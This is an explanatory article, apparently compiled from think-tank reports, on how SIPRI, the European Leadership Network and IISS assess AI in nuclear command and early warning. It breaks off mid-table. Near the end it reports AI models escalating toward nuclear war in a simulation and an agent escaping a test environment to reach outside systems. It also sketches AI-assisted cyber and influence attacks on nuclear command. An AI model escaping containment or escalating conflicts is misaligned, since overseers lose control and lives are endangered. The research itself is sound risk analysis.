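# European Security Institutes on AI and Nuclear Risk: SIPRI, the European Leadership Network, IISS and Others

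## What are these institutes, and why does AI in nuclear forces concern them?

Since 2017, a small group of European research institutes has studied how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the systems leaders use to command nuclear weapons, and how it could change nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The main ones are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the European Leadership Network (ELN) and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). All three call themselves independent but have close ties to governments.

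The institutes' interest in AI comes from an older worry that a nuclear-armed state may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on computers for that task from early in the cold war, but people made the final judgement. Newer software can do more of the judging.

### A foundation, a network and a defence institute

SIPRI is a foundation that the Swedish Parliament decided to create in 1966. Its *Statutes*, which the Swedish government adopted, commit it to scientific research on conflict and cooperation, aimed at understanding how states can settle their conflicts peacefully and keep a stable peace. The government pays part of the institute's costs and appoints its governing board, which chooses the director. About 100 people work there, using public sources. SIPRI's best-known products are its databases of arms transfers,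 military spending and arms production. It also publishes a yearbook and policy papers, and brings officials and experts together. For instance, its *Annual Report for 2024* lists a two-day exercise in which both groups worked through possible limits on autonomous weapons.

The ELN consists mainly of its members, who number more than 450, according to the European Leadership Network's *About* page. They are former ministers, military officers and diplomats, along with serving politicians and younger specialists. A small staff in London and Berlin writes reports and commentaries and organises meetings. The network grew out of a disarmament project. *The European Leadership Network* (2011) dates it to June 2010 and traces it to a partnership between a cross-party group of British parliamentarians and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. The ELN itself gives 2011, which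 fits the Charity Commission's *European Leadership Network* entry. That entry dates the company behind the network to February 2011 and its registration as a charity to June 2024.

In *The ELN at 10*, two founders of the European Leadership Network (ELN), Browne and Shetty (2021), describe how its original aim of multilateral nuclear disarmament widened over the first decade. By then the ELN believed disarmament would first require mutual security in the Euro-Atlantic area, which is why it puts effort into contact across political divides. According to its *Our Network Structure* page, one of its groups brings together over 100 younger specialists from Europe, including Russia and Turkey, and from the United States.

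IISS, founded in 1958, is a British charity and a company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders and its members guarantee its debts up to a small sum. It originally focused on nuclear deterrence and arms control, according to a profile on the World Health Summit website. It now covers almost anything related to armed conflict. Its flagship publication, *The Military Balance*, is a yearly assessment of armed forces that has appeared since 1959 and covers over 170 countries, according to its distributor, Routledge. IISS also publishes the journal *Survival* and the Adelphi series of short books.

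Much of IISS's influence comes from meetings. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024) counts 32 government ministers at that year's Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, and records smaller talks on nuclear doctrine in Islamabad and New Delhi. The staff who cover arms control and technology work in Berlin, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *International Institute for Strategic Studies* profile.

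The three bodies have different sources of authority. SIPRI is a peace research institute whose researchers study war to learn how states can avoid it, and readers can check its data. The European Leadership Network draws on former officials, such as retired defence ministers, who know from experience how governments handle a crisis and probably know the people who would handle the next one. IISS is a defence institute that assesses armed forces and strategies as they are, for readers who may want to prevent a war or to be ready for one. These are only differences of emphasis, since the charitable objects of IISS include conflict resolution and SIPRI counts weapons as carefully as any defence analyst.

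### Strategic stability and the second strike

All three fear losing strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a SIPRI essay collection edited by its researcher Vincent Boulanin (2019), uses a narrower definition from the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig. He defines stability as existing when countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means.

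Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, connects the two definitions. A government confident that enough of its submarines and missiles would survive the worst attack its enemy could launch has little to gain from firing first, and it can wait when an alarm comes in. A government without that confidence has a reason to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Because this depends on what a government believes, a state that wrongly thinks its submarines have become easy to find is under the same pressure as a state whose submarines really have.

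Soviet planners faced this problem. Petr Topychkanov, then a SIPRI researcher, writes in the same volume that they doubted their arsenal would survive a massive American strike. They therefore planned to launch as soon as their sensors reported incoming missiles, a policy called launch on warning. This policy avoids having to absorb an attack before responding, but a false warning could trigger a launch. In 2019 both Russia and the United States still kept part of their forces ready to launch on warning.

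### From sensor to launch order

Early warning means the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a possible missile attack. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support a leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. States keep the details secret, so outsiders rely largely on cold war history. The account in Boulanin describes the situation in 2019.

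The chain begins with satellites that look for the hot plume of a rising missile and ground radars that pick up objects in flight. Software has been used longest at this stage, because nobody could process the signals by hand in time. In the early 1970s, a Soviet general, Ivan Anureev, described how computers compared repeated observations to remove random noise, then calculated an object's altitude, direction, speed and time to target.

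The next step is assessment, in which duty officers judge whether the computers' output indicates an attack, a test or a fault. The American safeguard at this step is "dual phenomenology", which means comparing independent kinds of sensor. It worked in November 1979, when someone at the North American air defence command loaded an exercise tape by mistake and the warning computers showed a nuclear attack. The operators checked their radars separately and recognised a false alarm.

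If the officers believe the warning, they pass it to the political leader, who may have a few minutes to decide how to respond. As far as outsiders know, humans still make this decision. Computers may influence what information the leader sees, and decision-support systems, which are software that gathers information or recommends options, would influence it further. US officials have said they do not foresee any use of nuclear weapons without human authorisation.

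The last step is sending the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, and it too has been automated for decades. The United States has used its Strategic Automated Command and Control System for this since 1963, and government auditors found in 2016 that the system still ran on floppy disks. The Soviet Union went further with Perimetr, a system in service from 1985 that could send launch orders by radio from rockets in flight if other communications had failed.

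John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research describes a wider system, known as Dead Hand, that could use those rockets. Once leaders had switched it on, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as seismic shocks and radiation, and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no reply, it would pass launch authority to a few duty officers in a bunker. Topychkanov calls the whole system Perimetr, and published accounts disagree about how it worked. In Borrie's account, at least, the final step still required a person. After launch, software alone steers a ballistic missile, and nobody can recall it.

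Borrie compares the whole system to a dumb-bell. The two weights are detection and the response to an order, both heavily automated, and the bar between them is human assessment and decision. AI raises the question of how far software will extend into that human part.

### Written rules and learned patterns

The kind of software matters. In rule-based automation, engineers write down every step, such as sounding the alarm if one sensor reports a launch and another confirms it. Someone who reads the code can work out what the system will do with a given input. Such systems do fail, as in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip led American commanders to report that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. But technicians could find the chip and explain the failure.

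In machine learning, engineers instead supply examples, and the software finds statistical relationships in them. Boulanin gives the example of distinguishing cats from dogs in pictures. The difference is very hard to define mathematically, but a system given enough labelled pictures can learn to tell them apart. Machine learning can therefore be used for tasks that rules handle badly, including some in early warning. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, points out that a radar has to distinguish missiles from aircraft and birds. Software that learned to do this better could reduce false alarms.

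Nobody can read a system that learns from examples as they would read a list of rules. Engineers can see its inputs and outputs but struggle to explain the steps between, so they also struggle to predict how it will treat an input unlike its examples. Researchers have made a recognition system completely mislabel images by changing them in ways too slight for a human eye to notice, and an enemy could try the same thing.

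Another difficulty with using AI for early warning, and I think the most serious, is that there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on. Engineers can simulate an attack, but Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency cautions that simulated data can contain only what the simulation's designers put into it.

The institutes' arguments depend on the difference between software that follows written rules and software that learns. This difference is easy to miss because "AI" has been used for both, and many modern systems combine them. AI has been part of nuclear command for decades if the term includes software that follows written rules, but we can infer much less from that history about how a learned system would behave in the same role.

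### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. His screen showed five missiles coming from the United States. He had to judge whether the alarm was genuine and report to his superiors. He had no power to order a launch, and the main computer operated without his input.

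Petrov and his team checked the information they had but could not tell whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm anyway, and he was right. The satellites had misidentified light reflecting off clouds as missile plumes.

Two chapters of the SIPRI volume emphasize different parts of the Petrov story. Borrie stresses Petrov's reasoning that an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles, since the Soviet reply would be massive. Topychkanov gives more weight to Petrov's instinct and the limits of his post. Oko was one of several sources, and the others did not support its alarm, so Petrov's superiors might have caught the error even if he had passed the warning on. The familiar claim that one man prevented a nuclear war goes further than this evidence allows, although a false report from him would have made a bad decision more likely.

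If an automated step had replaced Petrov in 1983, the simplest rule would have been to forward every satellite detection as an attack, which would have sent this false alarm up the chain. A more careful rule would have required a ground radar to confirm the launch first. That would have stopped the false alarm without any need for intuition, but it would have used up precious minutes in a real attack. Much of the danger would therefore have depended on which rule the engineers chose, not on automation as such, and they could have examined that choice beforehand.

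A machine-learning system is harder to assess. If its training examples had included reflections like those of that night, it might have identified them correctly and raised no alarm. If not, it could have labelled them as missiles with a high confidence score. An officer in Petrov's position would then have had to overrule a system that was usually right and could not provide reasons for its output. People in other fields often fail to overrule such systems. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, has contributed to accidents in aviation and medicine.

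Neither kind of software would have treated five missiles as an implausible way to start a nuclear war unless its designers had anticipated the question. But Petrov's argument could have been wrong too, because a small opening strike against the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same on his screen. Another officer, trained to follow the checklist, might have reported an attack. Borrie similarly argues that the men in the Dead Hand bunker, drilled to act whenever the conditions are met, become part of the machine.

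## What did SIPRI's first study, from 2017 to 2020, find?

SIPRI's first study concluded that AI was unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself but could make one more likely. A government might fear that a rival's AI would one day threaten its second-strike capability, and respond dangerously before that AI existed. It might also put software into its own nuclear forces before the software was reliable, and cause an accident. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, June 2020) set out this case at the end of a two-year project.

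### Workshops and public documents

The nuclear project drew on a survey of autonomy in weapon systems that SIPRI had published in November 2017. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded the project with a grant. Few people had written about AI and nuclear weapons by then, and many of them had written in the abstract and from a Western viewpoint. The SIPRI team expected AI's effects to differ between regions, depending on factors such as the size of each side's arsenal and how quickly each side could adopt new technology.

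They gathered evidence in two ways, one of which was a series of workshops where AI specialists met people who worked on nuclear strategy and arms control. SIPRI held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing that September and Colombo in February 2019, and another in New York that brought the regions together. It also published a volume of essays for each region. Boulanin edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, which had 14 contributors and appeared in May 2019. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume, published that October, and Topychkanov edited the South Asian one, published in April 2020.

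The other was a search of public documents on the eight declared nuclear-armed states. The team left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. All eight had made AI a priority. The United States had published by far the most detailed military plans, and China and Russia seemed to be measuring themselves against it. France and Britain had only begun to work out what their armed forces would do with AI. India and Pakistan had published even less, and North Korea almost nothing.

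The documents contained very little on nuclear weapons. Boulanin acknowledged in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the final report, that answers about when and how states would adopt AI for nuclear purposes could only be speculative.

The evidence on North Korea was particularly thin. The team found university papers on neural networks for mobile robots and for detecting network intruders, and took them as signs of military use because the state controls all such research. Their summary of AI in the country's nuclear forces includes an entry for command and control, but its only support is that a relevant unit exists inside an intelligence agency. The team wrote that no public source showed North Korea using machine learning in its nuclear forces.

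Documents like these can show what a government wants others to believe about its plans and roughly what its engineers might be able to build, but not what software runs in a command centre. Most of the final report is therefore reasoning about what could happen, and should be judged as such.

### Where AI could enter nuclear forces

The team studied machine learning and autonomy, defining autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input. They were thinking of narrow AI, which is software built for particular tasks, and expected AI with a human's general abilities to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Their picture of separate programs for separate jobs is now out of date because general-purpose models are widely used.

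Early warning and intelligence seemed the most promising uses of AI. A surveillance drone equipped with machine learning could detect an unusual movement of troops or missiles by itself. Other software could search large amounts of intelligence for connections, or try to predict what an adversary was preparing. This could help stabilize a crisis by giving leaders a clearer picture and more time. But sensors that help one side see an attack coming may also help it find the other side's missiles.

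Boulanin and colleagues expected little change soon in nuclear command. Existing systems were already highly automated, and ordinary rule-based software could automate them further if anyone wanted that. Software built with machine learning was too unpredictable for the job. They did expect smaller improvements, such as better defence against cyberattack and long-endurance drones that could relay messages if satellites failed. The notable dissenters were two American experts, Lowther and McGiffin, who called in August 2019 for the United States to build a fully automated command system that used machine learning.

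That forecast of slow change may no longer hold. Sethi (2026) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that machine learning is increasingly part of nuclear command systems, despite a broad consensus on keeping humans involved. This claim is also hard to check because of the secrecy that limited SIPRI in 2020.

In nuclear delivery systems, machine learning could help steer hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at very high speed towards their targets, and autonomy could make nuclear-armed drones possible. A government can recall a drone, unlike a ballistic missile, so it has more time to reconsider after launch. But it could also lose control of the drone through a fault or a hack. Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Poseidon would have to operate autonomously because nobody can steer a vehicle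 remotely at that range in deep water. The United States was building a bomber that could reportedly fly without a crew, but an Air Force paper suggested that it would carry a crew on nuclear missions.

AI in conventional weapons could matter just as much. More accurate conventional missiles or stealthier drones might destroy nuclear launchers, and better missile defences might intercept missiles fired from the launchers that survived. Cyberattacks could disable missiles before launch. A state that cannot match such weapons may rely more heavily on its nuclear ones. Underlying these risks is a problem specialists call entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces overlap so much that an attack on one can look like, or become, an attack on the other.

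The team also saw benefits outside nuclear forces. Computer wargames might prepare leaders for a crisis, and software that reads satellite images might let more countries check whether others are keeping to arms control treaties. But such software needs a lot of good training data, and a government accused of cheating would have little reason to trust a system that cannot explain its findings.

The team thought the overall effect on stability depended on which side gained. If the stronger of two rivals used AI to improve its forces, the weaker would lose confidence in its deterrent. If the weaker caught up, each side would again be vulnerable to the other and neither could gain by striking first. This rule is useful for two countries but much less so for three, because an improvement that reassures India against China may alarm Pakistan.

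### The case of missile submarines

The argument is easiest to test on submarines that carry nuclear missiles. They are the most survivable nuclear weapons because the oceans are vast and sensors work poorly underwater.

Some analysts thought AI would end this. Autonomous vehicles could patrol for months without a crew or a constant radio link, and they might be cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers. Such a fleet could search much of the ocean, follow any submarine it found and perhaps attack it. If it could do that to all of a country's submarines at once, that country would lose its ability to launch a second strike from the sea.

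Naval experts had viewed this idea with "extreme scepticism", according to a 2016 article by Jonathan Gates that Boulanin and colleagues cite. Sea water muffles and distorts the signals that reveal a submarine, and placing enough sensors in the right locations is hard. Machine learning may pick a faint signal out of noise, but it cannot recover one that never reached the sensor. The team accepted this objection and did not expect submarines in the open ocean to become easy targets.

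They then considered a more modest threat, in which drones watch a narrow channel that a submarine may have to pass through to reach its patrol area. The drones could raise an alarm, and watching a channel requires far less coverage than searching an ocean. Following the submarine afterwards would be harder, since crews train to shake off pursuers. The threat is greatest for countries with few submarines and predictable routes, and the team named China, France, India and Britain. A country with only one submarine on patrol could lose its whole sea-based deterrent if an enemy detected and followed it.

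Suppose such a country sees a rival investing in underwater drones. It cannot tell how good their software is, but it has to respond before it finds out, because new submarines take years to build. It might put land-based missiles on higher alert, ready to launch on warning. The rival would see this and might raise its own alert level. Both governments would then have less time to check a warning, and a false alarm that once would have been harmless could lead to a launch, even if no drone had ever found a submarine.

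The physics supports the sceptics on the open ocean. There is also some evidence that governments would worry anyway, since the team found that Chinese experts took a marked interest in the threat to their small fleet. The step in this chain with the least support is the one from worry to higher alert. A worried navy could instead use decoys, quieter submarines or patrols in waters it controls, none of which brings a launch closer. Yet experts still list the danger, and Sethi counts fears about the survival of second-strike forces among the main ways AI could destabilize deterrence.

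### Reacting to weapons that do not exist yet

The same reasoning applies beyond submarines, because AI is unusually easy to misjudge. Inspectors cannot see how capable a program is in the way they can count missiles. Even a drone looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program is flying it.

Boulanin and colleagues listed five ways an insecure nuclear-armed state might react. It could race to build its own AI, expand or modernise its nuclear arsenal, or abandon a restrained doctrine such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It could also raise the alert level of its weapons or automate their launch. The team thought AI alone would be unlikely to cause a higher alert level and doubted that any major power would seriously consider full automation.

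The study's best example of an early reaction was Russia's response to the Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 American plan to preserve military superiority through new technology, including AI. Kashin and Raska claimed in a 2017 report that Russia aimed to respond with a wide range of new nuclear weapons. But Russia also had other reasons to build them, above all American missile defences and conventional strength. The example shows a government reacting to an expected technological lead, but not how much of that reaction was due to AI.

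The researchers preferred "capability race" to "arms race", partly because private companies led the field in AI and partly because the team worried that talk of an arms race could persuade governments to start one.

### How software could cause a crisis

A government that fears falling behind may also cut corners on testing. The team drew on experience with older automated weapons to describe three dangers. Operators can trust a machine too much, which is known as automation bias. They can also trust it too little, which the team saw in the American warship Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. And they can be unable to work out what is happening when they suddenly have to intervene in a mostly automatic system, which is why American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

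Participants at workshops in Stockholm and New York discussed a modern version of Petrov's false alarm, in which a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack. Some feared that officers would trust the system because it usually outperformed its predecessor. A Russian expert replied that false alarms "happen all the time" and that nuclear powers never rely on a single system. With machine learning, avoiding such reliance would mean using several warning systems with different algorithms and training data.

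This is a good safeguard only if the systems make different mistakes. Two programs trained on different simulations of a missile attack could still give the same wrong answer because their designers made the same assumption. Other participants objected that a poor or frightened state might not use duplicate systems at all.

Another scenario involved inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through actions not meant to have that effect. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object. It could be an autonomous torpedo, so Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States notices and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone that an American ally has lost control of without telling anyone.

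In December 2016, however, China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, with no serious damage to relations. Losing a drone matters less than losing a crew, so unmanned vehicles may sometimes calm a confrontation. But China could examine the drone and see what it was. The Murmansk scenario is dangerous because the Russians in it don't have that certainty.

Participants were more sceptical that a state would launch a first strike because software predicted an enemy attack. Leaders would probably want confirmation from spies or from sensors that had detected an actual launch. Some found it easier to imagine a state losing a conventional war and turning to nuclear weapons, although AI would then be only one cause of its weakness.

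### Avin and Amadae on the systems around nuclear command

Shahar Avin, a researcher on AI risk, and S. M. Amadae, who taught politics at the University of Helsinki, wrote one chapter of the Euro-Atlantic volume. Avin worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) looked beyond the launch system to everything that supports it, including communications satellites, planning simulators and the news that officials read.

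They began with an old requirement of nuclear command, that authorised people must always be able to launch and unauthorised people must never be able to. Engineers usually protect such a system by limiting the points at which an attacker can reach it, for instance by disconnecting it from networks. Autonomy adds such points, because an autonomous system needs many functions and sources of information. Machine learning also makes the system harder to protect, because its behaviour is hard to inspect.

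AI can also help an attacker, even against a country that uses no AI in its nuclear forces. In the chapter's first scenario, country A wants to be able to disrupt country B's nuclear command. A uses machine learning to search trade and procurement records and work out what equipment B uses. It then uses automated tools to check the equipment's code for common mistakes or, if it cannot get the code, to try huge numbers of inputs until something breaks. Finally, A attacks through computers hijacked in a third country and disguises the traffic as normal.

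In the second scenario, Country A runs a persuasion campaign against Country B. It profiles B's legislators, officers and potential recruits, then tests messages on them. Cautious people see stories about nuclear accidents, opponents of government spending see stories about the cost, and promising recruits see other job offers. The aim is to deprive B's nuclear forces of money and staff, or to make B less likely to respond to an ambiguous threat.

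Avin and Amadae noted that neither kind of attack was new in 2019, but AI could make both cheaper and harder to trace. The danger to stability comes from B not knowing whether A has broken into its systems. B may issue reckless threats if it wrongly thinks its systems are sound, or feel pressure to act first if it wrongly thinks they have been breached.

The chapter is weaker on the final step, from one compromised outlying system to an unauthorised launch. It acknowledges that this path is hard to trace and that the details needed to do so are partly or wholly secret. Its scenarios show that such attacks are plausible but don't establish how likely they are. The technical premise has held up well, however, since AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

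Avin and Amadae recommended keeping machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command and the intelligence systems that serve it. If nuclear forces also depended on a conventional surveillance system, they wanted governments to treat that system as nuclear. Boulanin and colleagues were less strict in the final report. They would have kept machine learning out of the most critical nuclear systems, above all command, until it could be reliably tested, but they also hoped it would improve early warning. The two groups disagreed about whether better detection is worth giving attackers more ways to interfere with the system. Without a reliable test, the stricter view seems safer for any system whose output could prompt a launch.

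They also opposed threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, because a victim may blame the wrong country. Instead, they wanted states to stop attacking one another's nuclear systems and to share good security practice even with rivals, since the United States, for example, could lose the most if Russia's nuclear command malfunctioned. A promise not to attack would be hard to monitor, though, because a victim can't easily tell whether someone broke into a network to spy or to sabotage it.

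### What the regions disagreed about

The Euro-Atlantic contributors broadly agreed that the main danger was armed forces ignoring the limits of current AI, and they worried less about superintelligent machines. The SIPRI team saw a risk that one side would mistake the purpose of an unmanned vehicle and escalate. It thought this risk was clearest in the Euro-Atlantic region, because Russia and the United States had nuclear weapons on alert and poor relations.

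In the discussions on East Asia, participants worried mainly about American superiority. Several experts argued that better American missiles and defences could push countries such as China to abandon their no-first-use promises. One thought this had not yet affected China's policy much, but warned that a "second strike" could in effect become a "third strike", arriving too late to matter. A Chinese participant in New York considered cyberattacks a more serious route to escalation than a deliberate American attack on China's nuclear forces. An American participant expected drones to lead to more low-level confrontations, but not to more escalation.

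Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that China's strategic experts are still concerned about entanglement.

India and Pakistan looked less exposed at the time. Both were at an early stage with armed drones, and they had recently shown restraint. After a suicide bombing killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in February 2019, each country carried out airstrikes on the other's territory, but reportedly neither changed its nuclear alert level. A Pakistani participant said Pakistan was more likely than India to escalate a conflict inadvertently, because it had weaker conventional forces and had not pledged to refrain from using nuclear weapons first.

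Indian and Pakistani participants worried more than others about disinformation, because a fake would need to fool only one government. The workshops concluded that making convincing fake videos took expertise and data that few groups had, an obstacle that has since largely disappeared. Both countries are now also rapidly adding AI to their conventional forces, according to Khan's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026).

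If deterrence depends on perceptions, the workshops produced real evidence by recording what Chinese and Pakistani specialists fear, which a study based only on Western documents would have missed. But specialists don't give launch orders. The final report mostly describes unnamed participants who "seemed to agree", without saying how many did. Even its statement that nuclear-armed states generally oppose giving up human control over launches relies on what participants said about governments. The project also had no North Korean participants, although the workshops repeatedly singled out North Korea as likely to adopt AI recklessly.

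### The measures SIPRI proposed

Some of the proposals were for engineers and armed forces, and any country could adopt them alone. Boulanin and colleagues wanted early-warning systems kept separate from launch systems, with a person as the only link between them. They also proposed that no launch decision should rest on a single source, and that trained analysts should check the warning systems' output. Operators would need more training as automation increased, because they would have to recognise its failures.

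Others were confidence-building measures, steps that states take to reduce mistrust without a binding arms limit. These required governments to tell each other more. A government could publish its policy on military AI, name an official whom others could contact about it, and explain how it kept human control over early warning. The team suggested starting with track-2 dialogue, which is talks between non-official experts, and having officials take over once there were ideas worth negotiating. The team saw promise in only one United Nations body, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, since the others had produced little for years.

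The most effective measures were also the least likely to be adopted. The team thought universal no-first-use promises would prevent many of the scenarios it had described, and taking Russian and American weapons off high alert would give leaders more time. Some Russian and American participants disagreed about no-first-use, and the team conceded that neither step was realistic in 2020. Both ideas are much older than machine learning, and the obstacles to them were political.

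Most participants thought a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons would be premature. Fully automated nuclear command was the only use that made all of them uncomfortable, and the team thought states might agree to ban it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement by October 2025 on keeping human control over nuclear decisions. A ban on automated command would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code of another country's nuclear command system, which no government is likely to allow. The team therefore suggested that states might have to accept a ban without inspections, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

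## What did the European Leadership Network find about AI in nuclear command?

The European Leadership Network published its main study of this question, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, in November 2023. In it, Alice Saltini, then the network's research coordinator, argued that the large models behind chatbots posed a different and greater risk than the older automation in nuclear command, and that governments should agree to keep the riskiest models out. She concentrated on the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), whereas SIPRI's team had covered nearly all the nuclear-armed states.

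### Four bibliographies and two workshops

Most published work on AI in nuclear command was about the United States, so the network commissioned bibliographies on Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking from experts outside government. Saltini researched American documents separately. The experts presented their findings at a workshop. A second workshop, with participants from all five countries, included two tabletop exercises. The players worked through a crisis in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

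The US State Department funded the project. The discussions were confidential. Saltini does not say how many people took part and reports no interviews with officials. The study is therefore good evidence of what specialists were writing and saying in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what their governments were building.

The sources were uneven, as the British and Russian material shows. British officials had published a good deal on military AI, including its use in combining intelligence, planning operations and detecting targets. But they had written almost nothing linking it to nuclear weapons, so Saltini relied on outside experts for the nuclear uses of AI. For Russia, every use listed comes from experts rather than official documents.

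The Russian experts described more advanced uses. They wrote that AI was already helping to guard sites and patrol routes and to manage combat operations. They thought it could also help plan a retaliatory strike and perhaps pass on launch orders semi-automatically. The British bibliography, the European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, focuses more on rules. Its recommendations for the P5 include practical norms for AI in nuclear command and a joint pledge to keep people involved in critical nuclear decisions. This doesn't show that Russia is ahead of Britain, because engineers who work on such systems rarely publish what they know.

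### What the five states want from AI

Saltini found that all five were interested in much the same uses of AI (early warning, surveillance, decision support and secure communications), though their reasons and worries differed.

American planners were the most open to using AI. They wanted it to give leaders more time to decide, improve early warning, send orders faster, and find and track enemy forces better. Chinese analysts feared that such AI could endanger a country's second-strike capability and tempt its rival to strike first. They saw uses for AI in China's own early warning, but thought it too immature to support nuclear decisions and worried about inaccurate or tampered data. The Chinese government held that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic forces.

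Russian analysts considered military AI necessary because Russia's rivals were investing heavily in it. Some wanted it throughout the command structure. They thought it would be especially useful for processing radar signals, where they considered the risk from a malfunction fairly small. That seems optimistic, since the false alarm of 1983 also began with a warning sensor. Other Russian experts worried that even limited uses could make a crisis less stable.

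French officials valued AI for training, logistics and data analysis but hardly discussed it in connection with nuclear weapons. Saltini attributes this to their view that the technology was too immature for serious treatment in nuclear doctrine, and to the traditional conservatism of French debate about deterrence. French officials worried more about other nuclear powers relying too heavily on AI. British officials also avoided linking AI to nuclear weapons, but promised to keep political control over the weapons. Saltini thought Britain would probably use AI to strengthen its communications with the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles.

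The published sources suggested that all five governments rejected complete automation of nuclear decisions. All five also recognised that operators might trust bad data, and each feared that a rival would adopt advanced AI first. But the usual phrase for human control, a "human in the loop", could describe either a president who questions the evidence behind each warning or one who has two minutes to approve a plan that software has written. Saltini could not tell how far the five governments meant the same thing by it.

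Saltini explained some of the differences by nuclear doctrine. A country that promises never to use nuclear weapons first would want AI for early warning and accurate retaliation, while one that might use them first would want it for early warning and quick decision support. Early warning comes first in both cases, so doctrine explains less than it seems to. Much of the apparent difference between the five countries may reflect how much each publishes.

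### Why large models are a different risk

SIPRI had already distinguished software that follows written rules from software that learns. Saltini also distinguished earlier machine learning, which could handle only a narrow set of problems, from deep learning, which passes data through many layers of artificial neurons. Large language models are deep-learning systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. With enough data and computing power, one model can do many jobs. A defence ministry could use it to summarise intelligence, compare plans and draft options, and a single weakness in the model could then affect all three.

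One danger is that large models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements with complete confidence. In early warning, a model might report a natural phenomenon as a missile. Saltini (2025) explained in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that hallucinations need not come from a malfunction, because these models work from statistical relationships that only partly match the real world. Engineers therefore cannot fix the problem by finding a broken part, the way they did after the false alarm of June 1980. The models are also opaque, like the machine learning that SIPRI's team studied.

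Large models also give attackers new opportunities. An enemy could tamper with a model's training data or the data it receives in use, and Saltini judged the available defences inadequate.

The remaining danger is misalignment, in which an AI system's behaviour does not match what people intend. Saltini's example is a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts. One produced the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world" for its move towards nuclear war. Saltini cautions that the researchers tested the models without special preparation. Developers could probably train this behaviour out, but a model's behaviour in situations unlike its training would still be hard to predict.

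Models have become far more capable since 2023, so evidence about a particular model's errors quickly goes out of date. But engineers still have no real nuclear attack to test them on. Concern about misalignment has grown as companies give models more freedom to act. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (July 2026), Nikita Gryazin discussed a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. Gryazin did not think this proved that a language model could penetrate nuclear command, but it did show that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough.

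### How players treated AI advice

In the network's exercises, many players preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. Information overload may explain some of this reluctance, since AI gave players more to absorb. Like participants in SIPRI's workshops, players asked for separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data.

Similarly, participants in the study behind *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, markedly discounted information from AI decision-support tools. Both results seem to count against automation bias, but people usually acquire that bias by working for years with a machine that is nearly always right, which a short exercise cannot reproduce. Saltini also noticed that younger participants trusted AI more.

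More troublingly, Saltini also observed that players' trust in the software seemed to depend on whether its advice matched what they already believed. A leader inclined to attack would find a recommendation to attack convincing, while a cautious leader would ignore it. Keeping a human in the loop offers little protection in the first case, because the person and the software reinforce each other.

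### A framework for judging the risk

Saltini wanted the P5 to develop a common method for judging the risk of using a particular AI model in a particular part of nuclear command. The report offers a first version, based on both the technology and how it would be used.

On the technology, assessors would ask how transparent the model is, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs and how much it improves with more data and computing power. They would also judge its reliability, which covers hallucinations, cybersecurity and alignment with human intentions. On use, they would consider how much the system does without human supervision. The scale runs from light automation of a single task, through systems that leave crucial decisions to people, to full autonomy. They would also place the function at one of four levels of impact:

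| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
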